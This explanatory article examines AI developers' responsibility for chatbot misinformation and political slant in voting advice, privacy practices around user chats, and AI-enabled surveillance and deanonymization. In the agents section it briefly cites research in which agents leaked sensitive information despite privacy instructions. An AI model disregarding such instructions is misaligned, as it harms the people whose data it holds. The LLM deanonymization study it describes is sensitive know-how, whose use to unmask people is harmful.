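# AI developers' responsibility for systematic surveillance, bias, polarisation and misinformation

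## What counts as systematic surveillance, bias, polarisation and misinformation

Surveillance, bias, polarisation and misinformation are four kinds of harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do to large numbers of people, often without anyone intending it. AI developers' responsibility for these harms is a subject in AI ethics and governance that draws on data protection law, research on discrimination and political science. It includes the question of who ought to prevent them: the companies that train AI models, the businesses and public bodies that build on those models, or the people who use them. General-purpose chatbots have made the subject more important, because one model may now advise millions of people who would once have asked a neighbour or rung a government office.

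In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported just before the American midterms that millions of people were turning to chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Some voters also ask chatbots to help them choose a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum and asked which candidate matched him most closely.

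Even routine questions about voting carry a risk. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and postal voting rules differ by state and sometimes by county. A voter who relies on last cycle's date can miss the deadline. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six leading chatbots on such questions for ten states, in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Before grading the replies, they compiled full answers from official sources. By that standard, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

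### The people behind a voting chatbot

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, which a company trains on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. After this initial training, post-training shapes how the model answers, such as how cautious it is or when it refers people elsewhere. A company that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. Some products are agents, which take actions such as searching, sending email or buying things, as well as answering questions. A voting agent might fill in the registration form itself.

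A chatbot on a county election office's website could involve several parties, which together form its value chain. A model developer trains the underlying model, partly on text from data suppliers such as publishers and public bodies. An application builder turns the model into a product for election offices. The county is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Voters are the users, and search engines or social media platforms may spread the chatbot's answers further. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

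Suppose the county's chatbot gives the registration deadline for 2024. The training text may contain the old date, or post-training may have rewarded a confident answer over a referral to the county. The application builder may have left web search off, or the county may never have updated its page. The voter sees the same wrong date in every case, but who could have prevented the error depends on its cause. Testers also find it hard to tell where an error comes from. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the system prompts and election safeguards of the consumer apps, so their scores for those five describe the models better than the products voters use.

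### The four harms and their boundaries

Surveillance is the organised collection or inference of information about people's identity, behaviour or views, used to monitor or influence them. Police cameras and many ordinary internet businesses fit this definition. The surveillance scholar David Lyon has no doubt that Google conducts surveillance, since the term is usually defined as routine attention to personal details for the purpose of influence or control. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes blanket surveillance of whole populations from targeted surveillance of particular people, and argues that AI extends both by helping to collect and analyse data.

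Every chatbot operator keeps some records, however, and most of them are harmless. If the county stores conversations for a month to find faults, it is only keeping records. It becomes surveillance when somebody runs those conversations through a model to guess each voter's party and passes the guesses to a campaign, even if no more data is collected. European data protection authorities drew a related distinction when they worked out which organisations must appoint a data protection officer. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016) count all tracking and profiling on the internet as regular and systematic monitoring. They treat payroll and standard IT support as ancillary to an organisation's main business, according to SCL's *Article 29 Working Party Guidance on Data Protection Officers*. The guidelines cover a narrow legal duty and do not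 define surveillance in general, but the distinction applies reasonably well here.

Group bias means treating or portraying some groups of people worse than others, or being less accurate for them. For Müller, bias occurs when a characteristic that is irrelevant to the matter at hand influences a judgment, so bias does not include different treatment that reflects a relevant difference between groups. For example, a Texan and a Coloradan should get different answers about postal voting because their states have different rules. English and Spanish speakers in the same Texan county should get the same answer because the same law applies to them, but all six chatbots did worse in Spanish.

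A real difference and a bias can also occur together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI specialists, quotes one who gives the example of kidney transplants. Patients' kidneys do differ, and doctors ought to take that into account. But some formulas for estimating kidney function are biased because they err unequally, overestimating it in certain patient groups, who then miss out on transplants and more often die waiting. The same expert asked what to compare the harm with, since the obvious alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover.

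Polarisation can mean that opinions move further apart or that political camps grow more hostile to each other. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, one camp averages 3 and the other 7. If the camps move to 2 and 8, the distance between them grows from 4 to 6 and opinion has polarised. If they stay at 3 and 7 but come to despise each other, they have polarised in the second sense. If a chatbot nudges everybody up by one point, the camps move to 4 and 8 but do not polarise, because they are as far apart as before. The nudge may well be improper influence, possibly caused by political slant, which is a consistent tilt in how a system handles opposing political views.

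A Dutch test of chatbots' voting advice produced a result that has been described as bias, polarisation and misinformation. Before the general election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the user had asked. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the user's input exactly matched their views. In its press release, the authority calls the advice biased. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) also quotes the authority as describing "a strong polarisation", with one party dominating the advice on each side of the political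 spectrum. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes the same finding as a form of misinformation.

These labels mean different things. The authority measured recommendations, and a lopsided set of recommendations is political slant. It is also false to tell a user that the PVV fits her best when another party matches her exactly, so International IDEA has a point. Showing polarisation would require evidence about voters, for example that people who took the advice moved towards the two poles. Polarisation is a reasonable worry, but the test could not establish it.

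Misinformation means false or misleading statements, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and includes disinformation, which someone made or spread in order to deceive. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a study of laws around the world, uses a narrower definition of misinformation, limiting it to falsehoods without malicious intent. The wider definition suits chatbots better because they can repeat a falsehood without making clear who started it. For example, a propagandist might plant a story on a topic with few reliable sources, and a chatbot might find it in a web search and repeat it to a voter, though the chatbot's makers never meant to deceive anyone.

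Honest uncertainty is not misinformation. If a court is about to rule on a state's identification requirement, "the rule may change before November, check with your county" is a good answer, and a confident answer either way would mislead. Omission is harder to classify, because a reply can mislead without containing a false sentence. De la Fuente and colleagues have a separate grade for replies that are correct at their core but leave out a step, so that a voter who follows them could still have their ballot rejected.

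A chatbot can give a voter a misleading answer without leaving them misinformed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that around one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for answers at the 2024 election, and found little evidence that conversational AI made people less informed. This finding is about people's knowledge in general, so particular voters in places where the rules have just changed could still get a wrong date and act on it.

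### Four tests for "systematic"

An effect is systematic if the way a system is designed, trained or run produces it repeatedly. Data protection lawyers often use the word more narrowly. The senses the Article 29 Working Party gives for "systematic" monitoring include pre-arranged, organised, and part of a general plan for data collection. The Dutch chatbots had two favourites, but the authority stressed that the bots were not deliberately biased and that the faults followed from how AI chatbots operate (The Jakarta Post, 2025). A definition that required a plan would miss most of what goes wrong with AI, so four other tests are more useful.

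The first criterion is whether the effect recurs. One wrong date is weak evidence of a systematic effect, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. De la Fuente and colleagues put each question to each model only once per language, so they call the differences between models indicative. The evidence for the gap between languages is stronger, because the gap appeared in all six chatbots, over 900 answers to ordinary voting questions in each language.

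The cause must also lie in design, training or operation. A chatbot that answers from memory when it should look up a date has a design fault, whereas a clerk who mistypes a date on one web page has had an accident. One can often identify the cause by changing one thing, such as switching on web search or translating the question, and asking again. The Dutch authority blamed training data that outsiders cannot verify, and wrong or outdated information from the internet. It did not run such experiments, so its explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

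The third test asks whether the developer or deployer foresaw the effect, or should have. Someone who knew of an unjustified risk and went ahead was reckless, while someone who did not know, but would have with reasonable care, was negligent. Each published study makes it harder to claim ignorance. The Dutch results came out in October 2025. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers asked several chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the chatbots recommended some parties far too often, and some models never put certain others first. A company that then offered voting advice without checking for this could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

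The last test is reach, meaning how many people experience the effect through the same model. RPC's *Data protection officers WP29* lists the factors that European authorities recommend for deciding whether data processing is "large scale": the number of people, the volume of data, the duration and the geographical extent. The same factors can be used to judge reach. An effect must pass the first two tests to be systematic, whereas foreseeability bears mainly on blame and reach on urgency. The weaker Spanish answers clearly pass the first test, and they easily pass the last because so many people use these products. Their cause is less certain, but the gap appears in all six models, which suggests that it comes from how companies train or test them. Any developer could have found it by asking the same questions in two languages.

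An invented example shows why reach matters. Suppose people ask one model 12 million voting questions a week and it gets 10% of them wrong, which makes 1.2 million wrong answers. Suppose also that each wrong answer happens to help one of two parties, say by giving a supporter of the other party too late a deadline. If thousands of unconnected clerks answered the questions instead, with the same error rate, their errors would help both parties. With errors as random as coin tosses, the gap between the parties would typically be about the square root of 1.2 million, or roughly 1,100 answers. But if the model's wrong answers all come from one shared error, such as an outdated rule that matters only to one party's voters, all 1.2 million can help the other party, a gap about a thousand times larger.

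The contrast would be smaller in practice, because clerks share handbooks and models vary their answers. An error shared across a model's answers can also be quicker to correct, because a developer that finds it can fix it for everyone at once, while retraining thousands of clerks takes months.

### Responsibility before a harm, liability after it

Responsibility for preventing a harm falls on those who can foresee it and do something about it, and it exists before anyone gets hurt. Liability is decided after the harm has happened, when a court or regulator determines who must pay or face a penalty, and normally wants proof of who caused what.

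The party people can complain to may not be the one able to prevent the mistake. Suppose a voter misses the registration deadline because of the county's chatbot. She knows the county and can complain to it, but the model developer, which may not be named on the page, may be the only one able to stop the same mistake in every other county. Whether she could win a case depends on the legal duties of each role, which differ between countries. Müller writes that she would also have to identify the responsible entity, prove what it did, perhaps prove intent, and find a court that accepts jurisdiction. The absence of a successful lawsuit against a developer is therefore weak evidence that the developer did what it should have.

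Saeri and colleagues break forward-looking responsibility into three parts: who ought to take the lead, who has the skills and resources, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. For the outdated deadline, the developer is highly skilled, the county has the clearest obligation to its own voters, and both contribute to the result.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues put these questions to 272 AI specialists between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts rated how severe 24 risks would be over the following five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming governments and companies took no new measures against them.

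False or misleading information ranked fifth, with a mean score of 3.44, while the top three risks all scored 3.49. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or comparable damage to society. The researchers describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

In a separate question, all respondents named the three risks that worried them most. Disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1%, and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality, the category closest to polarisation. The full name of the disinformation category is "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", so it is unclear how many of those who chose it were worried about surveillance. Discrimination and loss of privacy, which were separate categories, reached neither top five. That is weak evidence that they matter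 less, because a scale running up to a million deaths favours sudden disasters over unfair decisions that accumulate gradually.

The panel was much clearer about responsibility. It gave developers of general-purpose models a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. Members of the public affected by AI got 2 or 3, although the panel judged them and the users to be the most vulnerable. One participant compared this to social media, where individuals share falsehoods but platforms are the best place to intervene. Another objected that if we blame the manufacturer for knife crime, we will end up with nothing but blunt knives.

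The panel has limits. Its members chose to take part, 79% came from Europe or North America, and specialists in a danger tend to rate it higher than good forecasters do. Nobody asked them which countermeasures work. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreement over responsibility is largely a clash of values, which more data would not resolve.

### Who decides what is true or neutral

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a biased answer from a neutral one. Critics doubt this. They argue that whoever defines truth or neutrality takes a side, and that a government or company with that power will eventually use it against its opponents.

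The history of regulation gives them some support. Abbas and colleagues collected 409 laws, policies and proposals on false and harmful online information from 1995 to 2025. The earlier ones relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", and courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let officials decide what is true. Even the choice of which harms to worry about is partly political. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted news coverage of AI by type of risk and found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental damage.

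Much useful checking needs no general theory of truth. De la Fuente and colleagues could check the date of Election Day without defining neutrality, and Meta's chatbot got it wrong twice. The Dutch authority's best evidence is similar, because a user who agrees with a party on everything should see that party come first, whatever one thinks of the party. Lawmakers have moved in a similar direction. Abbas and colleagues find that since 2023 new rules have increasingly dealt with how platforms work, remedies for victims, and provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how and with what tool it was made. Laws that police truth directly are still among the most common.

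The evidence so far suggests that the reply works for narrow questions but less well for broader ones. The Danish researchers also placed chatbots on a political map and found them at the centre or to the left of it, but where the centre lies depends on the questionnaire and the country. An uneven spread of recommendations is also ambiguous, because the correct spread depends on who the voters are. Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, notes that slant can show in which arguments a chatbot emphasises, and no official answer key exists for that. Where official answers do exist, they are only as reliable as the office that issues them, which matters when the government is a party to the dispute. No office has the answer to a question such as whether a voter identification law is fair, so a tester can at most check whether the chatbot gives each side's arguments the same care.

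## Limiting what developers collect about their users

People usually have to reveal something about themselves to get good advice from a chatbot. The less of this information the company that runs the chatbot keeps, the less anyone can later use for surveillance. Suppose Ana tells a consumer chatbot that she has Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel illness, and asks whether she must tell her new employer. The company needs her message for a few seconds to answer. After that it can delete the message, or it can store it, scan it for danger, show it to staff, train a model on it, use it to choose advertisements or give it to the police.

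King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared how six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) handle such messages. The Stanford researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, following the links, and opening new accounts to find documents that appear only inside the chatbot. They coded these by hand, marking passages on topics such as retention or sharing, and a second researcher checked the coding. Many of the categories came from California's consumer privacy law, and the team added new ones for practices not named in the law, such as training on chats. The results describe May 2025, apart from a change that Anthropic announced that August.

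In February 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) made a similar comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It covered on-screen settings and warnings as well as policies. Both studies show what companies permit themselves to do, but the researchers could not check what happens inside the companies' systems.

### Input, storage and memory

Ana's message arrives with her account details, her IP address and information about her device. A developer can collect less by filtering out names, phone numbers and other identifiers, as King and colleagues recommend. Of the six companies, only Microsoft described removing such details from chats before training. Filtering is fairly cheap and limits the damage if data leak, but it fails when the remaining details identify the person. Ana never typed her name, but her diagnosis, the month she changed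 jobs and a question about her local hospital could still allow re-identification (finding out who is behind an anonymous record). Voice modes make filtering harder, because recordings also reveal stress and hesitation, and may pick up other people who never consented.

The company then decides how long to keep the conversation. Google's default for Gemini was 18 months, and users could change it to three or 36 months. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses to let it train on them and for five years otherwise, although deleting a conversation overrides the longer period. King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Keeping chats longer lets Ana return to the advice before her first day at work and lets investigators trace abuse over months, but it also leaves more for thieves, litigants and officials to obtain.

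However, a court can override a short retention period. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, a federal court order of May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even if users had deleted them. That December, a court in Manhattan ordered the company to hand 20 million conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, and the demand later grew to more than 100 million. Christakis (2026) notes in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that most of the people who wrote these conversations had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

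Memory features carry facts from one conversation into the next. If Ana asks for a meal plan a month later, the chatbot can take her illness into account without making her explain it again. But over a year, it also builds a profile of her health, work and worries. When King and colleagues looked, Microsoft and OpenAI both had personalisation on by default. A more cautious developer can save only what Ana asks it to, show her the list, and keep health memories out of unrelated conversations. The drawback is that the chatbot forgets useful things she never thought to save.

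### Human review and training

Most companies scan chats automatically for abuse and pass some of them to staff. Every company in Christakis's comparison reserves the right to let people read consumer conversations. Reviewers catch bad answers and false alarms that software misses, so banning human review would make the product worse and the scanning less fair. But contractors who reviewed chats for Meta routinely saw identifying details, according to journalists' interviews cited by King and colleagues. The journalists identified at least one user from the chats they were shown. A company can reduce this exposure by detaching chats from accounts, limiting who can open them and logging each access.

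Users often do not expect any of this. In Christakis's comparison, only Gemini warned people in the chat window not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Deleting a chat may not help, since a company can keep a reviewed copy for up to three years afterwards.

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers they studied train on consumer chats by default, including Anthropic, which used to ask for permission first. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Christakis also found default training at all five services he studied. Developers usually do not train on business customers' chats by default.

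Developers have a real argument for this default. Ordinary conversations show where a model fails, and Microsoft says that varied conversations help its models serve regional languages. This matters for the weaker Spanish answers about voting, because a model that sees few Spanish conversations may improve slowly in Spanish. Since few people ever change a setting, opt-in training would probably shrink the data and skew it towards people who volunteer.

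The argument for opt-in is that Ana came for advice about her employer and never agreed to anything else. A model can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on, though this is much less likely for a message that appears once than for a widely copied text. Once a model has been trained on her message, Ana cannot easily withdraw it. Opt-in fails if the request steers people. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an appeal to guilt.

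Companies may still train on a user's conversations after the user opts out. Christakis reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that at least two companies let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override the opt-out for that entire conversation, without warning the user. Google ties the training choice to chat history, so users who opt out generally can't resume old conversations. Developers could fix both problems without giving up training on user data by separating the training choice from feedback and chat history.

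The consent problem is more acute when users are children. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six developers appear to train on children's chats. They inferred this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because these companies accept users from the age of 13 and describe no separate treatment for minors. The inference is doubtful for Amazon, because a summary table in the same paper lists it as not accepting teenagers. The fourth developer, Google, trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. Microsoft excludes signed-in minors from training, and Anthropic does not accept minors, though it did not verify ages.

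### Advertising based on conversations

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers.

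A developer that sells advertising can match advertisements to the current conversation only, or also to the user's past. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's European policy, the company asks for consent before it uses earlier chats. For generic advertisements, it uses the current chat, location, time of day and device type without asking, citing a legitimate interest. In OpenAI's American advertising test, personalisation was on by default and drew on past chats and stored memories if the user had memory switched on.

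OpenAI argues that advertisements pay for wider access to AI and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Free users can turn the advertisements off, but they then get fewer daily messages. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reports that the company also says it does not share personal data with advertisers.

Advertisers can nevertheless bring their own personal data. The technology site 404 Media bought two advertisements to see how the targeting worked. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) found that advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear in, and can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers for OpenAI to match with its users. A list must have at least 25,000 entries before an advertiser can target the people on it, which makes it harder to single anyone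 out. Still, 404 Media had asked to reach people discussing privacy or AI, so it could guess what anyone who clicked had been talking about without OpenAI telling it.

Using months of past chats to target advertisements fits the definition of surveillance well, since the company infers people's interests from what they confide in order to influence what they buy. Matching an advertisement for a meal kit to a question about recipes is much milder. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey cited by Christakis, only 5% of American adults accepted the sale or sharing of health information from chatbots for purposes such as targeted advertising. Developers can do without advertisements, at least for now. Anthropic promoted Claude as free of them, and the head of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that there were no plans for them in Gemini.

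### Agents with access to other accounts

An agent connected to Ana's email and shopping accounts can find her employer's medical form and order the food her doctor recommends. To do so, it may read messages from her doctor, her sister and her new manager, none of whom chose to use the agent. In 2025, King and colleagues already saw agents blurring the boundaries between products. The second part of Christakis's study describes how agents add a record of real-world actions to the transcript. A thief or a court that obtains both learns what Ana did as well as what she asked.

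The developer chooses how much the agent can access. Standing access to a whole mailbox spares Ana repeated permission requests and lets the agent notice things she forgot, but access to one folder for one task limits what a mistake or an attack can reach. The developer can also delete the emails it fetched once the task is done, and tell Ana at the moment information passes to another service. Telling the agent to be discreet is a poor substitute for these limits. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which agents leaked sensitive information even when instructed to protect privacy.

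### Learning from totals, with differential privacy

A company can learn what people use its chatbot for without having staff read individual conversations. Software can label each chat by topic and show staff only the totals. But the software still has to process the text of every chat, and the totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a company publishes how many users in each town discussed Crohn's disease each week, and one town's figure rises from 119 to 120 in the week a user named Ana moves there. Someone who knows that nothing else changed can work out that Ana discussed the disease.

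Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let D be the data with Ana's chats and D′ the same data without them. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as counting users and adding a random number. M is differentially private if the following holds for every set S of possible results and for every pair of datasets that differ by one person, whichever of the two comes first:

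Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is a constant, approximately 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) means Ana's presence changes the probabilities less. The term δ (delta) allows for some probability that the limit fails, and it has to be tiny. With a million users and a δ of one in a thousand, a company could satisfy the definition while publishing each user's chats with a probability of one in a thousand, which would expose about a thousand people.

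The company could add a random whole number to the count for Ana's town before publishing it. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, with the probability halving at each further step. If Ana is in the data, the true count is 120 and the company publishes "120" with probability 1/3. If she is not, the true count is 119 and it publishes "120" with probability 1/6. Every other figure is also exactly twice as likely in one case as in the other. So e^ε is 2, ε is about 0.69, and δ is 0.

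Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that Ana had discussed the illness could raise that estimate to at most about 18%, even if they knew whether everybody else in town had. The published figure is within three of the true count 11 times out of 12, which is accurate enough for a count of 120 but nearly useless for a count of 2.

The protection weakens each time the company publishes a new figure. If it publishes one every week for ten weeks and Ana mentions her illness in each week, the factor of 2 can grow to 2^10, or 1,024, and in the worst case the 10% guess becomes 99%. The company must also count people rather than conversations, since thirty chats from Ana would change a count of conversations by thirty. And a differentially private count does not protect the raw chats, which stay on the company's servers unless it deletes them.

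### Processing that the company cannot see

If Ana runs the model on her own computer, the company never receives her chats and so cannot train on them. But as Christakis points out, local models are usually smaller and less capable, often lack memory and web search, and need equipment and skills that most people do not have. Keeping her messages private also depends on keeping her computer secure.

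Sealed hardware is a compromise in which the model runs on the company's servers, inside a part of the processor that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. The server gives the user's device cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Apple built such a system in 2024, and in May 2026 Meta announced an Incognito Chat for WhatsApp based on the same principle. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, neither Meta's engineers nor its logging systems can read the conversation. Users still have to trust that the chip has no serious flaw and that someone independent has checked the program.

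Christakis had proposed a broader protection two months earlier. His Sealed Mode would be a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for subjects such as health. The developer would not use these conversations for training or advertising, would delete them quickly, and would keep memories from them separate from the rest of the product. Staff could open a conversation only in defined exceptions, and an audit log would record each time they did. Unlike Incognito Chat, Sealed Mode would therefore allow staff access in an emergency.

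### Watching for danger or leaving users alone

Developers' access to users' conversations matters because companies sometimes report users to the police without being asked. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and Anthropic told the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025, OpenAI had suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

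The Tumbler Ridge killings are the best argument for monitoring. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented them, but someone planning violence may tell a chatbot what they tell no relative or teacher. Even therapists, whose work depends on confidentiality, may have a duty to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Monitoring also helps a company discover when its own model gives dangerous advice. A model inside sealed hardware can still refuse to help or suggest a crisis line, but the company would not know if it failed to do so. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who could then scrutinise the model.

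The case against scanning users' conversations for violent plans starts with how rare such plans are. Suppose a billion conversations a week include 100 genuine plans for violence, and a scanner catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 100,000 harmless conversations. It then flags 10,000 harmless conversations, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but only by reading what thousands of innocent people wrote in confidence, and they will still misjudge some. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop talking about violent or suicidal thoughts, including people whom a conversation would have helped.

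A system built to find dangerous people can be used for other purposes. Christakis describes "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would demand the names of everyone who typed a given phrase. Legal protection in the United States is uncertain. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the statute protecting stored emails also covers chatbot conversations, while Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes constitutional protection as an open question. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that a judge in one criminal case held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's chats with a chatbot.

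Cheon and colleagues try to set terms that both sides could accept. They would let companies report a user to the police only for serious danger to life or physical safety, based on facts in the conversation. A person would have to review the report first, and it could include no more data than necessary. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for someone who is plainly preparing an attack. Companies would have to publish their criteria in advance. They also recommend that companies send cases of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police, and tell users about a report once the danger has passed.

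The researchers then checked 27 public documents from six American companies in October 2026. Only OpenAI limited its reports to imminent threats to life or physical safety and stated that people make the decision. That finding depends on reading its safety notice as overriding its broader privacy policy. None of the six published the specific facts that decide a case, or said whether it tells users afterwards. The three evaluators, who also wrote the study, agreed on 41 of 48 judgments.

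On these terms, there is good reason to report someone who names a target and has bought a weapon, but little reason to report someone who is only angry or frightened. It is hard for outsiders to judge how often companies get the cases in between right, because companies publish almost nothing about how many conversations they report or how many of those reports were mistaken.

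## Keeping AI systems from being used to watch people

Deleting users' chats does not stop a developer's customers from using its model to watch other people. Police forces, employers, data brokers and stalkers could already collect public posts, number-plate records and camera footage, but they rarely had enough staff to go through it all. AI changes surveillance mainly by making this work cheap, because a language model can read the material, link the records that belong to one person and summarise the result.

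### What it costs to identify a stranger

The effort needed to identify people used to protect most pseudonymous accounts, for example. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. But using such clues required either neatly structured data or hours of skilled work on each person, and few people were worth that effort.

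Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from summaries of their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, handles and links from the summaries before giving them to the agent. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

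The researchers warn that these profiles were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page probably never tried hard to stay anonymous. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of users in two smaller sets from Reddit. The most realistic test used interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists' identities partly redacted. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and nobody could confirm them for certain.

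The agent relied on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change was the price. At $1 to $4 each, a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million. If a human investigator needed three hours per profile at $50 an hour, the same job would cost $150 million. Many governments and some companies could afford to spend a few million dollars on a purpose that would never justify spending $150 million.

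### When most of the matches are wrong

The 90% figure comes from a test in which every user had an identity to find. In real surveillance, most of the accounts searched belong to people nobody is looking for. As an illustration, suppose an agency has a list of 1,000 protest organisers and wants to find their pseudonymous accounts among 1 million accounts on a forum. Suppose also that its system finds 67% of them and wrongly matches 0.5% of the other accounts to a name on the list:

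- correct matches: 67% of 1,000 = 670
- false matches: 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995, or about 5,000
- share of flagged accounts that are right: 670 ÷ (670 + 4,995) ≈ 12%

Seven out of eight people the system flags are the wrong ones, even though it does not flag 99.5% of the uninvolved accounts. This happens because the people it looks for are rare, and the scanner for violent plans had the same problem. To get back to 90% correct flags, this agency would need a false match rate below one in 13,000.

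A careful operator can reduce false matches by accepting only high-confidence answers. Using a more elaborate method, Lermen and colleagues still linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile when they required 99% of the answers to be correct, compared with 0.1% for older techniques. But every account in this test also had a match, and the researchers note that any guess is probably false if a match is unlikely to exist.

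As with the scanner, human checking means looking into thousands of people who did nothing. An agency that wants to frighten critics may not mind the errors much, because they also scare uninvolved people into silence.

### How states already use AI to watch people

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six government systems from the first idea to current use. They include Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, live facial recognition vans in Britain, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The other three are from the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. The paper compares procurement notices, audits, investigative reports and official statements on each system across ten stages, such as design, testing and oversight.

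The study found that the same features enable abuse in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, contrary to its hypothesis that they would differ greatly. Governments used administrative data for policing or political punishment. Some systems encoded traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. Rules required human oversight, but operators often did not follow them. Centralised systems run by security agencies tended to escape formal oversight, while in fragmented systems responsibility was spread over so many organisations that none was accountable for the whole.

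Six cases cannot show how common any of this is, especially as the researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English. The systems are also specialised, so they are only indirect evidence about general language models. Still, the cases give a developer some idea of what to ask a government customer. For example, if the customer promises that a human will review every match, the developer can ask whether anyone checks if reviewers ever reject one, since the promise is worth little without that check.

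### What a developer can do about its customers

A firm could buy access to a language model and use it to identify a government's anonymous critics. The developer has several ways to prevent this, but each has gaps.

A developer can start with a usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, prohibited facial recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them. Honest customers can learn the limits from such a policy, and the developer has grounds to close the account of anyone who breaks it. But the developer can't act on a violation until somebody notices it.

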